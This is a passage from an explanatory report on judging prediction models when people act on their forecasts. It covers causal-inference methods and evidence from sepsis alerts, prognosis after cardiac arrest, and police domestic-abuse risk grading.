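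The last condition is that "visit" means the same thing in every record. Hospitals may record a five-minute phone call and an afternoon of nursing under the same code, and the estimate then applies to an unknown mixture of the two.

An analyst can also skip the weights and model the outcome, by estimating how unvisited patients of each type fare and applying those rates to everyone. Boyer and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches in a "doubly robust" estimate, which adds the weighted average of the model's errors to the modelled outcomes. Suppose the analyst has the right weights but wrongly models the readmission rate as 28% for everyone. Unvisited frail patients had 6.4 more readmissions than the model predicts, and the other unvisited patients had 6.4 fewer. The correction is (5 × 6.4 − 1.25 × 6.4)/200 = 12 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 40%. If the analyst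 instead has the right rates and the wrong weights, the errors are zero and the estimate is again 40%. The estimate is therefore correct if only one part is wrong, but if nobody recorded frailty, both parts are wrong and the combination is no better than either.

Treatment often starts after the prediction. Keogh and van Geloven, whose forecasts for liver patients came up earlier, deal with this by following each patient only until their care departs from the plan being evaluated, and giving more weight to similar patients who remain on it. When they broke the method's assumptions one at a time in simulations, the weighted estimates became biased, more for calibration than for discrimination. In one set of these simulations, the weighted estimates were still closer to the truth than the unweighted shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons. So imperfect weighting is usually better than none, at least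 for violations like the ones they tried.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Weighting fails when staff follow every flag, but an evaluator can still check whether outcomes jump at the score where staff start to act. Statisticians call this regression discontinuity. For the school that helped students whose predicted chance of graduating was below 50%, the evaluator would look for a jump in graduation rates at 50%.

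*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) gives a medical example. Doctors who suspect a blood clot in the lung often measure D-dimer, and guidelines recommended a scan with contrast dye for patients above a cutoff, typically 500 ng/mL. Goulden and colleagues used the records of 156,028 emergency patients to ask whether the dye causes lasting kidney damage. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. The age gap was much smaller close to the cutoff.

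Doctors didn't always follow the guideline, so the researchers needed two estimates. Crossing the cutoff changed kidney function by −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). Dividing this by the increase in the chance of having a scan gave an effect of −0.4 (95% confidence interval −4.9 to 4.0) for patients who were scanned because of the cutoff. The second interval is about four times as wide because the cutoff changed care for only a minority of the patients near it. The study found no sign of harm but couldn't rule out a moderate amount.

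The key assumption is that people just above and just below the cutoff are comparable. It fails if staff can nudge a score over the line to get someone help, or if another policy uses the same cutoff. Analysts check for warning signs, such as a pile-up of cases on one side of the cutoff or a jump in a characteristic the action couldn't have changed, like age. Cattaneo and Titiunik stress that passing these checks doesn't prove the comparison valid.

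Even a valid comparison is informative only about people near the threshold. A school that helps everyone above a 50% predicted risk of dropping out can learn what the help does for students at 50%, as researchers tried to do with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. The comparison can't show whether students with a predicted risk of 90% would have dropped out without help.

### Alerts that change the next score

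Hospitals often recompute a patient's risk score many times during a stay. An analyst who wants one score per patient may choose the highest, because it shows whether the patient ever triggered an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used the highest score and noted that an alert might affect later scores. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) works out what happens if alerts do affect later scores, but does not judge the earlier study's results.

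In Hait's example, the hospital scores each patient twice and treats anyone whose score crosses the cutoff either time. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points. A first alert also changes the second score. It sharply lowers the score for half of the patients and sharply raises it for the rest, perhaps because closer monitoring picks up worse readings.

When a patient's first score is just over the cutoff and treatment lowers the second, the first remains their highest. The group just above the cutoff therefore includes sicker patients who would have scored much higher without treatment. If treatment instead raises the second score far above the cutoff, the patient drops out of the comparison. As a result, patients just above the cutoff would have had a 40% risk without treatment, compared with 35% for those just below it. Treatment lowers the 40% to 36%, but the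 analyst compares 36% with 35% and concludes that the alerts did slight harm.

The usual check for a pile-up finds nothing, because as many patients left the group as joined it. In Hait's simulations, neither narrowing the band around the cutoff nor adjusting for patients' other characteristics removed the error. Using only the first score avoids the error, provided early and late treatment work equally well. A hospital can do this only if it kept every score and the time of each alert.

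### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Courts often assign cases to judges by rota, which is close to random. If some judges are stricter than others, similar defendants get different decisions.

Suppose two judges each get 100 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss their court date. The strict judge releases 60, and 6 of them miss theirs. The lenient judge's 30 extra releases came with 12 more missed dates, so defendants whom only the lenient judge would release have a 40% risk of missing court. The court can compare this with the risk its score predicted for them, even though the strict judge's files contain no outcomes for such defendants.

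*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same variation in a method called contraction, which tests whether an algorithm could do better than judges. The algorithm starts with the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released and picks the 30 riskiest to detain. That leaves 60, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer than 6 of those 60 missed their court date, the algorithm did better than the strict judge. Their outcomes are all on record because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants.

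Both calculations require the rota to give the judges comparable cases. The 40% figure also requires that judges affect court attendance only by releasing or detaining people. If the lenient judge also sends reminders, some of the difference in missed dates comes from the reminders. The analyst must also assume that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release.

Suppose the last assumption is wrong because the judges worry about different things. Both would release 50 of the defendants, 6 of whom would miss their date. Only the lenient judge would release another 40, 12 of whom would miss it, and only the strict judge would release the remaining 10, none of whom would. Each judge's totals are the same as before, so the calculation still gives 40%, but the true risk among defendants whom only the lenient judge would release is 12 in 40, or 30%.

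The approach also works for interventions such as nurse visits. If one team visits 80% of its flagged patients and another visits 40%, and the readmission rates among their flagged patients are 30% and 38%, the visits appear to prevent one readmission for every five additional patients visited. This again assumes that the patients are comparable and that the teams don't differ in any other way that affects readmission.

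### Reporting a range

If the assumptions look doubtful, an analyst can report the range of answers that the records allow. In the first version of the two-judge example, the lenient judge detained 10 defendants, so nobody observed whether they would have come to court. If the judge had released everyone, between 18% of the 100 defendants (if all 10 had come) and 28% (if none had) would have missed their date. This range requires no assumption about what the judge saw in those 10 people.

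In the 100-flag example, the institution acted on everyone, so the number who would have had the outcome without the action could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Adding an assumption narrows this range. If the action can't cause the outcome in anyone, at least 45 would have had it anyway, which rules out the self-fulfilling world. But a bank that raises interest rates can't assume this, because higher rates can cause some borrowers to default.

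Hait calculates ranges for the two-score hospital. If an alert can only lower later scores, or can only raise them, the pile-up check gives an upper limit on the error in the estimated effect, equal to the relative jump in the number of patients at the cutoff. In one case, treatment lowers everyone's second score by the same amount, and a fifth of the patients just above the cutoff are there because of it. The limit is therefore 20 percentage points, although the error is only 2 points with the outcome risks in Hait's example.

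When scores can move both ways, the analyst has to guess how much movement there was and check whether the conclusion still holds. In the example where a benefit of 4 points looked like a harm of 1 point, the analyst could be sure of harm only if the movement was less than 5% of the density of patients just above the cutoff. The true figure was 50%, and with that much movement the effect could be anything from a benefit of 9 points to a harm of 11. This result is inconclusive, but it would keep the hospital from abandoning a useful alert.

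### Correcting the accuracy of a system in use

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) offers a way to correct accuracy figures using an estimated treatment effect. The paper first shows how misleading the raw figures can be, using a simulation in which clinicians acted on alerts from a published hospital model with an AUC of 0.86 and prevented the outcome. As the simulated clinicians acted more often and more effectively, the AUC fell as low as 0.24, far worse than guessing, because most of the remaining bad outcomes were among patients the model had scored as low risk.

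Their correction needs the system's effect on the overall event rate, which is the rate with the system minus the rate without it. The corrected share of true alerts, known as the positive predictive value, is

observed share − (system's effect / alert rate).

Suppose 20% of patients trigger alerts, and 15% of those patients have the event, compared with 2% of the rest. If the system lowers the overall event rate by 3 percentage points (an effect of −0.03), the corrected share is 0.15 + 0.03/0.20 = 30%.

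An example with 1,000 patients shows why. The system issues alerts for 200 of them, and 30 of those 200 have the event. Another 16 events occur among the 800 patients without alerts. The system prevented another 30 events. If it affects patients only through its alerts, all the prevented events would have been among the 200 patients with alerts, so 60 of those patients would have had the event without the system. The other measures can be calculated from the same counts.

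| Measure | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are true | 30/200 = 15% | 60/200 = 30% |
| Sensitivity (share of events with an alert) | 30/46 = 65% | 60/76 = 79% |
| Specificity (share of non-events without an alert) | 784/954 = 82% | 784/924 = 85% |
| Share of patients without alerts who have no event | 784/800 = 98% | 98% |

Corrected sensitivity is 1 − a/b, where a is the event rate contributed by patients without alerts (here 0.016) and b is the overall event rate without the system (here 0.046 + 0.03). Repeating the calculation at different alert thresholds gives a corrected AUC.

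The 3 points are difficult to estimate. Ansari and colleagues estimate how much the treatment helps the patients who get it, rather than comparing event rates before and after a hospital installed the system, because patients and treatments change too. Suppose that before the system arrived, doctors treated 10% of patients and lowered their risk by 20 percentage points, preventing 2 events per 100 patients. Now they treat 20% and lower their risk by 25 points, preventing 5 per 100. The system's contribution is the difference, 3 per 100. The treatment effects have to be estimated with a method such as weighting, so the correction has that method's weaknesses too.

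Ansari and colleagues warn that simply adding the treatment to the prediction model as another input can make matters worse. Doctors treat sicker patients, so the model may learn that treatment goes with higher risk, and then predict even more events among the patients whom treatment is protecting.

In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. When the system raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the uncorrected share of alerts that were true was off by about 65%. These results are good evidence that the algebra is right but weak evidence about real hospitals. The simulated clinicians gave no weight to anything that only they could see, so the simulations didn't test the assumption most likely to fail.

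Ansari and colleagues calculate the error that results if this assumption fails. If the estimated treatment effect is wrong by the same amount before and after deployment, the error in the share of true alerts is that amount times the increase in the share of patients treated, divided by the alert rate. In the example, overstating the benefit by 10 points would raise the corrected share from 30% to 35%. They add that the error is close to zero when treatment is rationed, as with intensive-care beds, because the system can't increase the number of patients treated. But the system still changes which patients get beds, so the estimate may no longer be wrong by the same amount before and after deployment, as the calculation requires.

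The method also fails if the system affects patients who receive no alert. Suppose that 6 of the 16 events among these patients happened because nurses were busy responding to alerts. The system has then prevented 24 events overall, and the formula gives a sensitivity of 77%, but the true figure is 60/70, or 86%. Ansari and colleagues limit the method to yes-or-no outcomes and to one prediction per patient or hospital stay, which excludes the repeatedly updated scores that Hait studied.

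### Watching for change while people act on the predictions

A hospital that only wants to know when a model has stopped working may not need a corrected accuracy figure. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes watching only patients who received standard care, since no additional treatment altered their outcomes. Clinicians tend to give additional treatment to patients with high predicted risk, so those who received only standard care don't represent all patients. The procedure therefore checks whether standard-care patients with a given predicted risk still have the outcome as often as they used to, rather than tracking the group's overall accuracy.

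The procedure keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions. Among ten patients with a predicted risk of 30%, three events leave the total unchanged and six raise it by 3. An alarm goes off when the total over any recent stretch passes a limit, which the designers set so that a model that hasn't changed triggers a false alarm only, say, 10% of the time. Unlike weighting, the procedure doesn't require an estimate of each patient's chance of treatment, which is an advantage because that chance shifts as clinicians gain or lose confidence in the model.

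One of two assumptions has to hold. Either clinicians' choice of whom to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or it shifts the rate among untreated patients by a constant amount. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% do have that risk, but the rate among the untreated is 25% because clinicians treat those who look worst. If the untreated rate later rises to 35% and the 5-point gap hasn't changed, the risk for the whole group has risen to 40%. The second assumption is weaker than the usual one because it lets clinicians use unrecorded information, as long as they keep using it in the same way. It fails if they begin to distrust the model and rely more on their own impressions. In a simulation where this happened just as the model deteriorated, the procedure's power fell by 30%.

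Ansari and colleagues object that the procedure becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, just when the raw figures are becoming more misleading. The simulations by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues only partly support this. Greater trust hardly delayed the alarm when risks changed equally among patients with high and low predictions, but it caused a long delay when risks changed mainly among high-risk patients, because clinicians were treating nearly all of those patients and so removing them from the monitored group. Ansari and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that an alarm doesn't show how accurate the model now is.

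Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested the procedure on old records. They trained a model to predict nausea after surgery and applied the procedure to later patients in a registry of 2,434. It raised an alarm in late 2020, after the running total had begun to climb in May. By then the pandemic had changed which patients were having surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm was useful, but it couldn't be used to separate these causes. When the researchers retrained the model every ten patients, the procedure raised no alarm.

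In Feng and colleagues' 2023 simulations, monitoring the raw figures was the fastest way to detect a change in risk that affected all patients, but among the slowest in other cases. It was fast partly because the share of true alerts had already dropped when clinicians started acting on them. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the most reliable tested for groups of patients whose predictions were too extreme, and it needed no weights. Assigning treatment at random sped up detection only when the change affected treated patients. When the change affected untreated patients, randomisation slowed detection because it left fewer of them to observe.

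A hospital should therefore consider which patients a model is most likely to fail on before choosing how to monitor it. If they are patients whom clinicians almost always treat, very few of them will appear in the records of untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues mention using a holdout group in that case, where that is ethical.

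## What has been found in hospitals?

This problem existed in intensive care before AI did. After doctors restart a stopped heart, many patients stay in a coma because the brain went too long without oxygen. Doctors examine them and run tests to forecast whether they will recover. If the forecast is poor, the doctors and the family often agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a 62-year-old patient, Hans, for whom withdrawing life support may well be reasonable, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

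Early warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can instead be self-defeating, because prompt treatment may prevent the predicted event.

### Withdrawal of life support after cardiac arrest

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, followed 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre, 1,677 of whom died in hospital. More than half of these deaths (867) came after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Only 246 of those who died met the criteria for brain death.

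Many of these decisions came early. Half of the withdrawals took place within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. A quarter of the patients who recovered consciousness and left hospital alive were still in a coma after 91 hours. In a multicentre study by May and colleagues (2019), which Stanford Health Care summarises, doctors withdrew life support in 43% of cases and did so early in 17%. All the patients in the early group died, while 21% of similar patients without early withdrawal had a good outcome.

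A researcher who tests a prognostic sign against such records will usually count every death after withdrawal of life support as a poor outcome, and so as evidence that the sign works. Assuming instead that these patients would have recovered doesn't help much. In the data from Elmer and colleagues, 26% of patients had a good outcome. If everyone whose outcome was uncertain had recovered, the figure would have been 86%, and the records alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

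Elmer and colleagues tried to narrow it by asking 38 specialists about the 1,431 uncertain cases, which included deaths from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four specialists reviewed each case by video, with the original brain scans and recordings. Each then estimated the patient's chance of leaving hospital conscious if life support had continued.

| Chance of recovery | At least one specialist gave this estimate | All of them did |
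|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of cases | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

A patient counted toward the 64% if even one specialist saw a 1% chance of recovery. The median estimate was below 1%, so the specialists thought that most of these patients would have died or stayed unconscious anyway. Their estimates may have been too low, though, because they knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to make prognoses in a field where a wrongly pessimistic forecast seldom comes to light. The researchers also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, and the specialists gave all of them a good chance. That is mildly reassuring, but those files ran up to the patient's discharge and so contained much more information.

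### Where doctors rarely withdraw life support

Better evidence comes from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares 497 patients from two international trials, whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, with matched patients from Korean and Italian studies in which doctors seldom or never withdrew it. The matching used age, details of the arrest and the number of unfavourable signs each patient had from European guidelines, such as absent eye reflexes, certain patterns of brain activity and extensive damage on a scan. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities after six months.

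| Unfavourable signs | Matched with | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Korea | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more | Italy | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| Any number | Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Any number | Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

For patients with two or more signs, a forecast of "no good recovery" was correct whether or not doctors withdrew life support. But without withdrawal, 15% of these patients in Korea and 25% in Italy were alive after six months, all with severe disability, so a forecast of death would have been wrong for them. The same signs can therefore predict one outcome very accurately and produce a partly self-fulfilling prediction of another.

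The percentages in the lower rows understate the difference for patients whose prognosis was unclear. About half of the matched patients had two or more signs, and none of those had a good outcome, so all the good outcomes came from the other 148 patients in Korea (37%) and 94 in Italy (46%).

These figures probably overestimate the good outcomes lost to withdrawal. The matching did not account for whether a patient was still in a coma when doctors decided whether to withdraw life support, and doctors don't withdraw it from someone who has woken up. Lagebrant and colleagues also estimated that 17–18% of patients in the withdrawal group would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued. That is nearly 90 people, or about 3% of everyone eligible in the two trials. Yet when the researchers matched all eligible patients, with or without withdrawal, 31–32% on both sides of the match had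 a good outcome. Differences in care could hide a gap of three percentage points, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it is a good reason to treat it as an upper limit.

The finding about two or more signs is stronger. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with that many signs had a good outcome, which is consistent with a true chance of up to about 0.7%. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose life support was not withdrawn in the first four weeks. A third of them, 33 patients, had a good outcome a year later. Doctors tested the eye reflexes of 29 of these 33 in the first week and found none in 5, so that sign alone would have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for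 those 5. None of the 33 had two or more signs within 14 days, but with so few patients, the true rate among people who do well could still be several per cent.

One hospital kept some patients on life support despite poor findings and saw no unexpected late recoveries, according to *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*. Doctors' expectations can still affect this kind of evidence because, as Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors who can't withdraw life support may treat a patient less intensively if they expect the treatment to fail.

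### What guidelines ask for, and where AI comes in

The Resuscitation Council UK's 2025 guideline recommends that doctors wait at least 72 hours, rule out lingering effects of sedatives, and predict a poor outcome only when at least two signs agree. It also recommends discussing prognosis separately from withdrawal, which should also depend on the patient's wishes and general health. *The neurological phoenix* (2025) explains that the European guideline on which the UK one is based now formally recognises an "indeterminate" group and recommends observing these patients for longer. Longer observation gives them more time to recover and lets the hospital see outcomes that it would otherwise never see.

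Some trials separate the forecast from the decision even further. Under the protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), an outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis and gives no recommendation about withdrawing life support.

Doctors often follow a looser standard than this. In the trials that Lagebrant and colleagues studied, 38% of the patients with enough tests to judge had fewer than two signs when doctors withdrew life support. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* (2023), a Japanese study of patients put on a heart-lung machine during resuscitation, found that doctors decided to withhold or withdraw treatment in about a third of cases, at a median of two days.

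All this evidence concerns tests and clinical judgement, but AI is playing a growing part in prognosis after cardiac arrest and in decisions about how intensively to treat, according to a 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. A model trained on records from hospitals that withdraw life support after one unfavourable sign will learn that patients with that sign almost never recover. If doctors then rely on the model when deciding whether to continue treatment, new records will show the same pattern.

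Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how retraining could make this worse. In their hypothetical example, a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the hospital doesn't offer ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance, even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them.

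### Was the Epic Sepsis Model a victim of its own success?

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite loop, in which fluids and a steroid prevent the dangerously low blood pressure that a model predicted for a patient with sepsis. They suggest recording how often staff follow a model's advice, because if accuracy falls while staff follow the advice closely, that might be a sign of success. Adherence alone can't show whether the model is working, though, because staff might be closely following a bad one.

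The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known disappointment in this field. Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of up to 0.83, but the AUC was only 0.63 in a 2021 validation at the University of Michigan. According to Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while issuing alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

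Even if treatment prevented some of the sepsis the model predicted, the model could not have caught 80% of the cases that would have occurred without treatment. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis on record, and the model flags 180 of the 1,000, including 23 with sepsis, and misses the other 47 cases. If treatment after the alerts had prevented half of the sepsis that flagged patients would otherwise have had, then without treatment the model would have caught 46 of 93 cases, or 49%. For the model to have caught 80%, treatment would have had to prevent 165 cases, but only 157 flagged patients had no sepsis on record.

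The usual definition of sepsis weakens the excuse further. Researchers search records for organ damage together with a suspected infection, and they count an infection as suspected if there was a culture order (a test of blood or another body fluid for microbes) and at least two doses of antibiotics. A clinician who responds to an alert by ordering both therefore makes the patient more likely to count as a case, and although the antibiotics may save the patient's life, they seldom remove the sepsis from the record.

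*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had switched to a second version of Epic's model. The first version kept running silently, so staff couldn't respond to its predictions. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 7–14% of the old version's flags were correct, compared with 13–26% of the new version's. The old version was weak even when nobody was acting on it, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

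The new model's advantage may be somewhat inflated. Its alerts were live and could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that sepsis rates didn't change after the switch. This is only partly convincing, because alerts could shift diagnoses from unflagged patients to flagged ones without changing the total. The hospitals were also already using the old model's alerts, so alerts had influenced the earlier rates too. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

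### When a model reads the clinician's suspicion

Another flaw in the first version of Epic's model was that it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model's score could rise because a doctor was already worried. If the patient met the definition of sepsis a few hours later, the warning would count as early and correct, but the doctor would have learned nothing from it.

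This flaw can make a useless system look accurate. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, every case of sepsis includes a culture order. A model that flagged everyone with a culture order would therefore catch every case that clinicians had recognised by the time the case met the definition, using only information the staff had supplied.

Evaluators can test for this by ignoring predictions made after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. When Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) did so for Epic's first model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Wong and colleagues applied a similar test to the second version, taking the earliest order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis) as the first sign of suspicion. The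 AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and for correctly flagged patients the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order. The second version does seem to pick up something that staff have not yet acted on.

Running the model silently does not prevent this problem, because clinicians' orders still influence the model. A hospital could run a model silently for a year, measure an excellent AUC, and then find that its alerts come after patients have started antibiotics.

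Measured accuracy also depends on how evaluators count predictions. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and many studies judge it by whether a patient's score ever crossed the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version by that method, but only 0.62 when each prediction is judged separately. The patient-level test is easier, which explains the gap without any effect from treatment or feedback. When scores were counted individually in the study by Wong and colleagues, at most 4% of those above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis.

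### What happens to patients

One of the most encouraging early results on whether warnings save lives came from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022, *Nature Medicine*) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. But the study was not randomised, and clinicians may have been slower to confirm alerts for patients with confusing symptoms, who may be more likely to die whatever anyone does.

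Two randomised trials from 2025 give firmer evidence. Arabi and colleagues, in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced alerts in random order across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. The alerts came from a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so the trial supports prompt warnings in general but provides little evidence about the value of more sophisticated models.

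In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in the United States to use a machine-learning system called CONCERN or continue with usual care. The risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in the units with the system. CONCERN is designed to use clinicians' suspicions. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them and write notes more often, and the system turns these patterns into a warning that the whole team can see. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model detected something before the staff did would consider this a defect, but it may be enough for the patient that a nurse's worry reaches a doctor sooner.

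The trial also found 25% more unplanned transfers to intensive care. This suggests that acting on warnings can reduce deaths while increasing transfers. Many deterioration models predict a combined outcome such as "death or transfer to intensive care", and a model's accuracy on that outcome could stay the same despite both changes.

### How large is the distortion?

Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If no one acted on the flags, 20 of the flagged patients and 9 of the other 900 would die. If acting on the flags reduces deaths in the flagged group by 36%, about 13 die instead of 20. The share of flagged patients who die falls from 20% to 13%, and the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.75. That drop would set off some monitoring alarms, but the AUC would still be well above 0.50, the level of random guessing. Larger drops are possible, as in the simulations by Ansari and colleagues described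 earlier, but only if treatment prevents far more of the deaths than these trials suggest it does.

Withdrawal of life support has a much larger effect because it almost completely determines the outcome. Of the 497 patients in Lagebrant and colleagues' withdrawal group, all but five died. Among matched patients with fewer than two unfavourable signs, a forecast of "no good recovery" came true at least 99% of the time after withdrawal, compared with 63% in Korea and 54% in Italy. Even if withdrawal caused only a quarter of that difference, it would make the forecast look about ten percentage points more accurate than it is. For patients with two or more signs, the distortion is close to zero because withdrawal changed whether they survived but not whether they recovered.

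## What has been found in policing, courts, schools and welfare?

Police officers, judges, teachers and benefit officials seldom have as much power over what they predict as a doctor who withdraws life support, which almost settles whether the patient dies. Several evaluations in these fields found that acting on predictions made no measurable difference to the outcome. If acting on a forecast changes nothing, recorded outcomes are a fair test of its accuracy, and nobody can excuse a poor score by claiming that the action prevented the predicted outcome.

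### Forecasts of repeat domestic abuse

When police in England and Wales attend a domestic abuse incident, an officer asks the victim a set list of questions called DASH. The officer then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk, using the answers and their own judgement. High-risk cases go to a meeting of several agencies, which might arrange a safety plan, new housing or help with a restraining order. If this protection works, the officer's forecast is self-defeating, because it led to the help that prevented further abuse.

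*Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) studied 154,102 incidents between current or former heterosexual partners in Greater Manchester and checked whether police recorded injury or a sex offence in another incident between the same two people within a year.

| Officer's grade | Incidents | Followed by repeat violence | Share |
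|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 13,829 | 2,277 | 16.5% |
| Standard or medium risk | 140,273 | 17,734 | 12.6% |

Officers had given a lower grade in 89% of the cases that led to repeat violence. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the grades had an AUC of 0.51 and were right 81% of the time, while predicting no repeat violence for anyone would have been right 87% of the time. In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021) also found that the conventional forecasts were less accurate than a simple rule based only on the overall rate.

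These figures fit two explanations. Officers may be unable to tell which cases are dangerous, or they may identify them well and the protection may then reduce the violence almost to the ordinary rate. To find out which, Black and colleagues used weighting to compare high-risk cases with similar cases that had a lower grade. They estimated that the protective process reduced repeat violence by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, with standard errors of 0.5 to 1 point, so they could not distinguish its effect from zero. Using the same method, they found that pressing criminal charges reduced repeat violence by about 5 points, or almost 40%.

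The protection would have to be far more effective than the estimates suggest for the forecasts to have been accurate. The largest reduction within the estimates' margins of error is about 2.6 percentage points, or some 350 prevented cases. Counting all of those as correct forecasts raises the AUC only from 0.51 to 0.52. An AUC of 0.60 would require protection to have prevented about 3,900 cases, cutting the rate in the high-risk group from 45% to 16%.

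Weighting can't adjust for danger that an officer noticed but nobody recorded. The records were unusually detailed, covering the victim's answers, the couple's history and how readily each officer gave high grades. Even so, among cases without criminal charges, a high grade appeared to increase repeat violence by 1.6 points. Unrecorded danger is a more likely explanation than harm from offering victims help, although some earlier experiments found that arresting certain perpetrators provoked retaliation. An error of a few points could hide a modest benefit of the protection, but correcting it wouldn't show that the officers predicted violence well.

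*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) develops a correction for forecasts that change the outcome. Existing methods need cases to reach decision-makers at random, as with judges on a rota, but police forces don't send officers to incidents that way. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) outlines the alternative. A causal forest, a machine-learning method built from many decision trees, estimates how much an intervention changed the risk in each case. The researchers then work backwards from the recorded outcome to the one that would have followed without the intervention.

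Suppose 100 protected victims suffer 16 repeat attacks, and the forest estimates that protection lowered the risk in cases like theirs by 10 percentage points. Without protection, there would have been about 26 attacks, so about ten of the apparent false alarms were correct forecasts.

In the Manchester data, the correction gave officers more true positives and fewer false positives, as expected, but their skill was still low and in some cases worse than chance. The correction relies on the same assumption as the weighting, so unrecorded danger could bias it too.

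Grogger gives reasons for the poor forecasts that are unrelated to the forecasts' influence on outcomes. Officers get little training in risk assessment and little feedback on how their cases turn out. They treated almost every "yes" on the questionnaire as a sign of danger, although 13 of the answers were associated with lower risk after the researchers controlled for the other information. Officers gave too much weight to threats to kill and overlooked perpetrators' alcohol and drug problems, which did predict repeat violence and featured in nearly 40% of incidents. A statistical model that used only police records forecast better than the officers but still not very well, with an AUC of 0.64, and adding the questionnaire hardly changed that.

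All of these studies depend on reported violence. A victim whose partner faced charges might be afraid to call the police again, which would make the charges look more effective than they were. Black and colleagues therefore separated incidents that the victim had reported from those that someone else had. Charges reduced repeat violence by 4.8 points in the first group and 5.9 in the second. If victims' fear of calling explained the result, the reduction should have been larger in the first group. High-risk grades had no clear effect in either group.

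### Chicago's list of people at risk of being shot

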